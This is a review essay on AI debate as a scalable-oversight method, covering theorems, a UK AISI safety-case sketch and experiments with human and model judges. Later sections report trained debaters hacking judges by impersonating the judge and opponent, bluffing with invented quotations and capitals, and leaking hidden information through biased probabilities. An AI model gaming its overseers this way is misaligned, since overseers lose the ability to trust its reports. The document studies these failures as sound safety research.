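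0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Alice therefore gets nothing from hiding an error that she can't find either.

Now suppose that all 100 steps are true, and Bob gives the same estimates. Whichever step Alice picks, she gains only 0.01. The protocol can barely distinguish her true argument from the false one, so it rejects both. To win, she needs a stable argument, one in which small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the 100-step chain, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false, so ρ is 100. If the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do, then 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, have to be wrong before the majority is lost, so ρ is about 4.

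Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable, with effort comparable to Alice's. Stability still matters for usefulness, because an honest Alice may lose without it. If Alice can answer every subquestion she raises and her arguments are stable, then at equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of all questions correctly, where the designers choose ε. With ρ = 4, three levels of subclaims and ε = 1%, she is right on more than 95% of questions, provided each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. Bob's effort also rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each level, so in practice the steps of a 100-step argument would have to be nested in small groups.

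Three of the paper's authors later found that an earlier version defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

The protocol rewards Bob for giving honest probabilities when he is unsure and Alice for avoiding long chains of uncertain steps, both of which are good habits of reasoning. But in the last round, points depend on how closely Bob's probability matches a human answer that the proof treats as correct. If people reliably accept the general population's rate at the clinic, Bob loses points for doubting it.

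### Sensitive debate and its claim to be optimal

Prover-estimator debate also has two theoretical weaknesses, which are that its guarantee holds on average over many questions and that Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's. The October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues removes both by using the rule described earlier, under which Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to small errors. In this version, Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to each one. If the total sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that affect the conclusion more, and the debate moves to it. At the lowest level, a person decides whether Alice's answer is right.

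Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. For every individual question, the theorem guarantees that if Alice's original answer is wrong, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Developers would need to run the debate 293 times to catch her with 99% probability, whereas checking every subclaim at the bottom would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements if there were 99 subclaims at each level. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

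Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is instance-optimal, meaning that for any particular argument of this kind, no protocol can work with substantially fewer human answers if it can only ask people questions and use their answers. In the example with three levels, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 human answers, even with an honest Bob helping it. The proof compares two oracles that agree on nearly every question but lead to opposite conclusions. A checker can't tell them apart unless it asks one of the few questions on which they differ.

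In this proof, both oracles are right, because the true conclusion is whatever follows from the oracle's answers. The model includes no independent fact about the patient that an oracle could get wrong. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgement as a black box, and going further would mean relaxing that assumption. Classical results in complexity theory benefit greatly from examining the algorithm that does the judging, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person, which would amount to reading the code of human judgement.

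### Fidelity to a standard

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The safety-case sketch from UK AISI uses M for the impractical process described earlier, in which people, or a model of them, judge the end of every branch of the argument tree. The sketch separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that debate gives nearly the same answers as M would, and that M's answers are true.

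The theorems for the protocols support the first claim. They show that debate is faithful to M, which is built from human judgements. If those judgements follow a bad rule, debate will apply that rule to larger questions than anyone could have answered before. On this reading, the proofs show how to extend a standard of reasoning but not how to improve it.

I think this is mostly right, but it needs a qualification about what the standard is.

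In the 2018 theorem, the judge reads the whole exchange before deciding. A judge who would accept 9% at first may switch to 81% once Alice explains why the clinic's rate fits, and an optimal Alice will find that explanation if it works on this judge. Debate then yields the answer the judge would accept after hearing the best arguments on both sides, which may be much better than the judge's first opinion. This is close to what Askell and Irving hoped for, but the theorem assumes a fixed judge and doesn't show that a given judge would accept the better rule.

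Later protocols leave less room for this, because the person usually sees only a narrow question at the end of a long chain. Such questions save time but hide the context in which someone might notice that a rule doesn't fit. UK AISI points out that prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so a debater could again change what a word means from one subclaim to the next without being caught.

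Fidelity also covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice's probabilities have to be accurate only to within a small tolerance. She can bias each one slightly and still win with a correct answer. In the paper's model, these biases can together reveal information about an unrelated matter, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Many ways of arguing therefore earn the same reward, and a correct verdict doesn't determine which of them a model will learn.

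### Mistakes that judges share

Random mistakes are fairly easy to handle. If each of 101 raters has an independent 30% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority will be wrong less than once in 50,000 times. If each has a 60% chance of making the same mistake, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. The doubly-efficient protocol reduces noise by asking the same question repeatedly, which gives a very accurate estimate of what people think, including any mistakes they share.

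Stability helps a little, because the conclusion in the drug example survives if up to 16 of the 66 favourable studies turn out to be bad, even if all 16 fail for the same reason. But suppose that only 49 of the 99 studies really support the drug, and another 17 appear to because of a statistical error that judges regularly miss. Alice claims 66. Under the sensitive-debate protocol, Bob should have about a 26% chance of picking one of the 17 and exposing her. He does pick one that often, but the judge approves it every time, so he never wins.

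Irving designed his 2025 proposal for this kind of mistake. It lets Bob overrule some of the human answers. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones, so Bob may overrule the answers to any set of questions up to that size. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium only if she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

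At the clinic, this rule would stop Alice from winning with 9% just because judges accept the wrong base rate, since Bob could overrule them. But the rule doesn't give judges a better standard, and it wouldn't necessarily help Alice win with 81%. Bob could also overrule the answers that support the clinic's rate, so she would need another way to support her conclusion, such as records of how many earlier patients who tested positive had the condition.

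It also matters a lot which questions the fraction refers to. If clinic cases make up 0.5% of the questions people ordinarily face, and people get 80% of them wrong, those mistakes add only 0.4 percentage points to their overall error rate. But if debaters learned to steer 40% of their debates towards such cases, the same weakness would cause errors in 32% of debates. Irving warns that trained debaters may well lead people into unusual cases like these, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't establish that debate is safe.

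In the comments, a reader raised the related concern that everything relevant to one narrow question may be a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could overrule all of it and leave Alice with nothing to argue from. The reader asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question. Bob does so in the more detailed version that Irving sketches.

In another comment, someone asked how to measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. One suggestion was to have larger teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions. This can reveal mistakes people make in a hurry, but not ones the experts share. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which its proposer admitted "isn't amazing". That measures how cautious developers can be in practice, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

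UK AISI's sketch assumes that random errors will average out during training and concentrates on systematic ones. It requires limits on how far human judgements depart from the truth and how far the model that stands in for people departs from those judgements. UK AISI suggests testing human judgements in mathematics and other fields where the answers can be checked, but notes that good results there may not carry over to other fields. It also says that nobody yet knows how low the systematic error would have to be.

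In the sketch, the system keeps training by debate after release so that its behaviour doesn't drift. This continued training preserves whatever standard the judges' verdicts reward, including any mistake the judges share.

For questions whose answers can't be checked, UK AISI proposes looking for signs of known biases in people's judgements. This would probably catch a judge who ignores base rates, because the better rule, Bayes' theorem, is already known and psychologists have documented how people depart from it. The method would miss a mistake that nobody has recognised yet.

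## Whether judges reason better after hearing a debate

The proofs take the judge's standards as given, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how real judges respond to arguments. A debate might lead a judge to a better verdict, give the judge a better reason for it, or change how the judge reasons about later questions. Researchers have mostly measured the verdict, because they can check it against a known answer. The debaters in these experiments had not trained on judges' verdicts, so the results concern only the judges.

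### People and models judging unfamiliar facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues in October 2026, reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true statement in each pair. In a pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, each arguing for a different statement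 in at most 100 words a turn.

A judge can give the right answer after a debate because they already knew it. To control for this, the researchers asked people beforehand what they believed about the topic in general, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Each person then picked one of the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and answered again. Nobody judged more than one debate. Other people took part in a consultancy, where a single model argued for an assigned statement, true or false, and answered their questions.

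Ninety-two people answered a question before and after reading a debate. Of these, 38 (41%) were right before and 53 (58%) were right after. Nineteen corrected a mistake and four gave up a correct answer. Of the 80 people in the consultancy, 41 were right before and 39 after. Sixteen corrected a mistake and 18 gave up a correct answer, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among people who read a debate.

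The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the groups are small. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and chance could explain the difference between their final scores of 58% and 49%. Most of the improvement came from people whose general belief was false. Only nine of these 45 people chose the true statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards, so more than half still sided with the debater who was wrong.

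Carro and colleagues also tested group judging. In one experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading the debate and was 62% after the discussion, which also made them more confident. Accuracy rose more with voting. The researchers sorted the answers of people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority answer in each. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% afterwards, or 46% and 65% with votes weighted by confidence.

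In a hybrid protocol, one person discussed the debate with two language models. The researchers had instructed one model to hold the true general belief and the other to hold the false one. People's accuracy rose from 50% to 54% after the debate and 57% after the discussion, but neither change was significant. The model with the true belief improved from 84% to 99% after the debate, then fell to 88% after the discussion. The model with the false belief rose from 22% to 33%, then fell to 24%. Both models reported confidence between 84 and 89 throughout, so the person could not have used this to tell which model was right.

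Results varied when language models judged the debates alone. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though not quite significantly. Three other large models changed by three points or less, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The paper's title could give the wrong impression, because although people's accuracy rose more than any model's, they finished at 58%, while the five large models finished between 79% and 96%. The models had probably been trained on the relevant facts already, so the debates had little to add.

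To study models that started out wrong, the researchers instructed them to hold the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. These results are weak evidence that models resist good arguments, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have found these instructions contradictory. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from the assigned point of view.

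The small models had a more basic problem, in that their judgments depended largely on the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement appeared first and 42% when the same argument appeared second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. Debaters trained against such judges may learn to exploit weaknesses of this kind.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. They also suspect that debate works best when the judge knows less than the debaters but can still follow their arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability, and the small models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. They call this interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

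### Missing information and missing skill

A judge in the clinic case might say 9% because nobody has mentioned that 30% of the clinic's patients have the condition. This is an information gap, and once Alice supplies the figure, the judge can answer 81% without reasoning any differently. A judge might instead know the figure but believe that the general population's rate is always the right one to use. This is a skill gap. More facts about the clinic won't close it, so Alice has to explain why the clinic's rate fits the patient better.

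Only a judge that lacks reasoning skill needs a better standard of reasoning. If debate helps a judge that lacks only information, it does so by supplying evidence, as it did for the image classifier in the original debate paper.

Human judges in the October 2026 experiments mostly faced gaps in information. In the debate about supersonic flights, the debater defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. In the same round, before seeing that point, the opponent argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The inference is valid but the premise is false, and a judge who has never heard of Concorde can't find the error by reasoning more carefully. Carro and colleagues chose structurally simple questions so that the difficulty would come from specialist knowledge.

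Earlier experiments created information gaps by hiding a text from the judge. In a 2022 experiment, one-turn and two-turn debates did not significantly improve people's accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and better debaters, many from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

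Michael and colleagues also examined why judges reached wrong verdicts. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could challenge their latest reasoning. The second kind of mistake concerns how judges reason, because stopping as soon as an argument sounds convincing is a bad habit even when the evidence is good.

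Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI debaters. Judges who could not see the text answered more accurately after a debate than with no help or after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Human judges were more accurate than language model judges.

Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, tested both kinds of gap on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, everyone had the same material and the judge was usually a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every set. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge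 could do badly just by believing it. The team therefore also had the judge answer without help. Debate beat this baseline when the judge could not see the article, but gave weaker judges little or no advantage when everyone had the same material.

When the models could choose which answer to defend, a single consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the debater had chosen wrongly, although they also rejected slightly more correct answers. An opponent can therefore make a judge less likely to accept a wrong answer, even where debate barely improves average accuracy.

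### What debate does to existing opinions

The judges in most of these experiments had no strong opinions about the answer, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy in consultancies went from 61% to 60%.

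Debate mainly helped people with mainstream beliefs keep their correct answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against their correct answer, they kept it only 40% of the time. Sceptics improved after both debates and consultancies, with no significant difference between the two.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, but not by as much as the comparison with consultancy suggests. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. The scores were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Somebody who always said 50% would score

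0.5² = 0.25

so people who had heard a debate did only slightly better than someone who never committed to an answer. People who had heard a single consultant did considerably worse than that.

Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the debaters' arguments to see how they persuaded people. Both models found conflicting evidence in 67% of the debates, but found debaters pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%. This suggests that the judges heard plenty of counterevidence but very little criticism of reasoning. The debaters also had source material that the judges lacked, so information from that material could account for much of the judges' improvement.

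### Weak judges on code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, May 2026) tested the skill gap more directly. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. One copy of a strong model wrote an answer and defended it, and a second copy criticised it. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem and the whole answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy, the first copy defended its answer without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong, which made this a fairer baseline than consultancy with assigned answers.

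The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who always gives the same verdict can still have high accuracy. Each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", has its own F1 score, which combines how often the judge was right when giving that verdict with what share of the answers that deserved it received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 80% of answers are correct and a judge accepts every answer, the judge's accuracy is 80%, but the F1 scores are 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is about 0.44.

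They also reviewed transcripts to see how judges had reached their correct verdicts. The last two columns of the table give the share of these verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Own checking in consultancy | Own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
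| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in the consultancy. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before. In training, accepting a wrong answer is usually the worse mistake, because it rewards the reasoning that led to it.

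Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited, and neither held in the other two. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, and with only five pairings, the researchers could not separate the effect of the two conditions from that of general ability.

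This study is unusually informative about judges' reasons because it includes transcript reviews. In the successful pairings, the judges already did their own checking in nearly all the reviewed consultancies. Debate therefore helped by giving them something worth checking, such as an input on which the program would fail, and not by making them more careful. Alice does something similar at the clinic when she points to the group the patient belongs to.

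Debate made the gpt-oss judge's reasoning worse, although its verdicts alone didn't show this. Its score hardly changed when a critic joined in, but the share of its correct verdicts that it had checked for itself fell from 82% to 31%. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

Judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the opening statements. They benefited from an opponent's objection but gained almost nothing from the replies to it, which is a problem for the idea that the truth comes out through a long exchange. The result may not hold for human values or scientific plans, where an objection may be much harder to settle than one about a failing program. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether the replies would be useful in training.

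### Experts who try to settle their differences

If judges struggle to choose between two experts, the experts could try to agree first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a paper for a July 2026 conference. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and after each exchange each model could keep its own answer or adopt the other's. After up to five turns, a much weaker model gave the final answer.

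On average, the judges were right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. In double consultancy, where each expert argued separately and the judge read both cases, they were right 57.0% of the time. So on average the judges did worse when the experts answered each other in a debate than when they didn't interact. On the hardest questions, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, chose the correct answer in only about a third of debates, less often than if it had picked one of the two debaters at random.

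These results count against the hope that any judge will side with the better argument. But they don't show that disagreement resolution improves how a judge reasons, because the judge rarely had a disagreement to settle. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The method's accuracy is therefore essentially the accuracy of the answers the experts agreed on, and it was slightly below the 64.6% that the better expert in each pair scored alone.

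Results differed considerably between the two pairs of experts. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, disagreement resolution scored 67.6% and debate 46.3%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the scores were 56.5% and 52.2%, and double consultancy beat both at 59.3%. GPT-4o changed its answer too readily. Half of its changes were from the wrong answer to the right one, but 36% were from the right answer to the wrong one. Demski wanted to reward debaters for conceding when the other side was right, but GPT-4o's results show that a model can concede very often without being good at telling when it should.

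When Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges, disagreement resolution lost its advantage and debate did slightly better. They suggest that a capable judge can learn from the conflict between two experts, while a weak one is confused by it. This fits the other 2026 experiments, where small models followed the order of the arguments or summarised them without checking them. It also fits Askell's suggestion of a threshold above which debate brings out a judge's better qualities, though that threshold seems to depend heavily on the task.

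Under disagreement resolution, both experts may settle on a wrong answer, leaving nobody to object, and a judge who always accepts their agreement will accept it. Debate was meant to avoid this risk. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith. Two experts who share a bad standard of reasoning would also have no disagreement about it to resolve, which matters for Shah's claim.

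### Whether judges keep what they learn

A judge who has learned a better rule can apply it even when both debaters overlook it, so it matters whether a debate changes how people judge later questions.

One of the October 2026 experiments came close to testing this. After reading a debate about one pair of statements, 89 people answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read the debate about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Before reading the debate, 45 of the 89 people (51%) were right about the statements it covered, and afterwards 52 (58%) were right about the new ones.

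Carro and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. The evidence for that is weak, because a score of 58% was not significantly better than guessing and the before-and-after figures come from different questions. More importantly, people only needed to carry over a fact. Somebody who has just learned that Concorde carried passengers can work out the answer about the accident, even if they reason as they did before. Participants also answered straight after the debate, so the experiment couldn't show whether the effect lasted.

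In other studies, judges decided several debates, so they had a chance to learn. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after each debate, so any improvement could have come from that feedback rather than from the debates. In the COVID-19 study, people judged an average of about nine debates and gave an unaided answer before each one. If those unaided answers became more accurate from the first debate to the last, that would be some evidence of learning, but the study's accuracy results instead compare answers given before and after a debate on the same claim.

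The closest evidence about lasting change comes from a study of conversations with a single chatbot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. A chatbot then discussed each item with them, using evidence from web searches, and tried to persuade them of the correct answer if they were wrong. Afterwards they judged new items alone.

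People's accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had the chatbot's help. But in week 4, their accuracy on new items they judged alone was 15.3% lower than at the start of the study. Their unaided accuracy before the conversations did not change significantly over the month. People changed their minds about particular stories but did not get better at spotting fakes, and they may have got worse.

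Debate may not have the same effect. The chatbot gave people the answer along with reasons to believe it, and nobody argued back. A judge in a debate has to choose between two cases, which takes more thought. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because people judged only a few items alone in each session. But the study does show that people's verdicts can improve a lot with assistance while their unassisted judgment doesn't improve.

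People can learn to judge better. Rani and colleagues cite research in which teaching people about informal fallacies made them better at detecting fake news, and Irving and Askell cite similar evidence for training in probability. Both kinds of training teach a general method. A debater, by contrast, is trying to win one argument and has no reason to teach the judge anything useful for later debates, although a good explanation may do so anyway.

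Researchers could test this with the earlier examples. One group would hear Alice and Bob argue about the clinic patient, while another would simply read that the answer is 81%. A few weeks later, both groups would estimate how likely it is that a payment flagged by a bank's software is fraudulent, with no debaters to help them. The question would include the fraud rate for all payments and the rate for payments of that type. If the debate group were more likely to choose the rate that fitted the payment, they would have learned something about reasoning that they could use on their own. None of the debate experiments described here included a test like this.

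## What models learn when they are trained by debate

Shah's claim is about how a model works after training, without an opponent or a judge. Testing it requires training a model by debate and then examining what it does alone. Few researchers have even trained a model this way, because training two debaters at once costs more and is harder to keep stable. The most informative experiment so far is reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which eleven researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shah, published in August 2026. They tested whether an opponent reduces judge hacking, which is winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right.

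### Mathematics problems with a critic

The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. One copy of a model, Alice, wrote a solution that ended in a final answer. A second copy, Bob, wrote a short critique of the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge ran eight times on each debate, so if it judged her answer correct six times, Alice's reward was 6/8 = 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. Alice and Bob could think in private before writing, but the judge and the other player saw only what they wrote afterwards. The judge did not change during training.

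The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the single-model baseline, the same judge ruled on Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. In the other, a program checked Alice's final answer against the known one, which gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve. For debate and the baseline, the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, not to set rewards. They also measured accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

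This measurement is relevant to Shah's claim because it covers only Alice's first answer, which Alice writes before Bob contributes anything. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising, while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. At its peak, accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% with the answer checker. Debate therefore recovered

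(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

or about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the known answers.

The absolute gain is two problems in every hundred. The baseline had already improved by about six points without an opponent, since the model started slightly below the judge's own score of 66.7%. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high with debate. On a task without known answers, developers using the baseline could not tell when to stop training.

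The researchers also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is

(65 × 15 − 15 × 5) / √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20) ≈ 0.49

If Alice learns to persuade the judge to accept 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20, even though the judge is still correct 72% of the time. The coefficient fell steadily during training in the baseline, but remained stable for much longer with debate.

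### What Alice and Bob learned

In the baseline, where nobody argued back, Alice learned to write passages impersonating the judge or Bob. About 30% of the way through training, 90% of Alice's solutions contained such passages, and by 60% nearly all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss gives a secretary nine numbered letters during the day, in order, placing each on top of a pile. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders could the remaining typing happen? Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first. Each of the other seven letters is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon.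 If *k* of the seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is

Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 7 × 2⁶ + 2 × 2⁷ = 704

In the baseline, which had no Bob, Alice's solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws" and approving comments from an imaginary judge. The real judge repeated the assumption about letter 9 and accepted the answer.

With a real opponent, Alice did not use these tricks in its solutions late in training, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some of Bob's critiques were good. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. Alice worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it, which gave a product of about 15.86. Bob pointed out that no permitted numbers reach the limit, and the judge checked this at length and ruled against Alice. The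 true minimum is about 15.97.

Checking that a limit can be reached is a sound standard of reasoning, and this verdict rewarded it. If Alice then made the same check before answering other problems, debate would have taught the model a better way to reason. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether this happened, because they don't record which habits produced the correct answers. The standard also wasn't new to the judge, which could confirm Bob's point itself.

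Bob also picked up worse habits. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team report that Bob used bold type and capitals, and insisted that some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw required the judge to rule against Alice. They see this as judge hacking. Their results depended on the word limit, which applied to critiques but not to Bob's private thinking. In the preliminary runs without the limit, Alice's accuracy collapsed.

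The default instructions told Bob to be an "Honest Broker", who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because Bob's reward depended on Alice losing, whether or not Alice was right. Bob ended up behaving the same way when the instructions instead asked for the strongest evidence against Alice. In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. With the usual judge, Alice learned to ignore this and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. In both cases, the reward overrode a clear written instruction. Developers who find a better standard of reasoning therefore can't rely on adding it to the debaters' instructions, and have to make sure that the verdicts reward it.

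A debater may also recognize the correct answer but fail to convince the judge. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones well when the researchers trained it on known answers, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. If the second explanation is right, a debater that has found a better rule may have just as much trouble getting the judge to accept it.

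The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, but she also began writing in capitals and making accusations against Bob. Alice's first answers became more accurate even though the arguments that followed became less honest.

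The researchers accept some of this. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts, and they say that Bob may even lie, since developers keep only Alice's first answer. But Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and about half of each training batch teaches it to play Bob. The researchers mention that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. If Bob's habits also carry over into the model's ordinary work, the model could solve problems more accurately but argue less honestly when asked to review a colleague's work.

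Some simpler remedies worked less well than debate. In a preliminary experiment, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose the one it considered better, as people do in preference learning. Alice hacked this judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps also led to lower accuracy. These results suggest that some forms of feedback teach better reasoning than others, but they come from one model judge and one kind of task.

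### How people's judgement enters the training

No person judged any of these debates. The DeepMind team expects current AI systems to provide the rewards for training the next generation. This is partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too many for a person to review quickly. The team thinks people should "design the rules governing the debate", audit the results and revise the protocol.

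The experiment already contained some human standards of this kind. The judge's instructions were to ignore persuasive language and to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it. The rule about advanced results is a standard of reasoning that Alice could learn through the verdicts. The rule about persuasive language shows the limits of the approach, because Bob's emphatic style sometimes worked anyway, and debaters learn from what judges do even when judges fail to follow a rule.

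People can revise the rules when training goes wrong, as the word limit shows. But the researchers could measure the collapse in accuracy only because they knew the correct answers. An auditor without those answers could easily miss a regular mistake such as the 9% at the clinic, which would have no visible sign like capital letters.

For tasks without known answers, the team suggests checking the results with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. This would catch mistakes that the stronger model recognises, but not ones it shares with the judge. The team also suspects that models trained intensely enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. If so, even after giving the judge a better standard, people would have to keep checking how debaters had learned to satisfy it.

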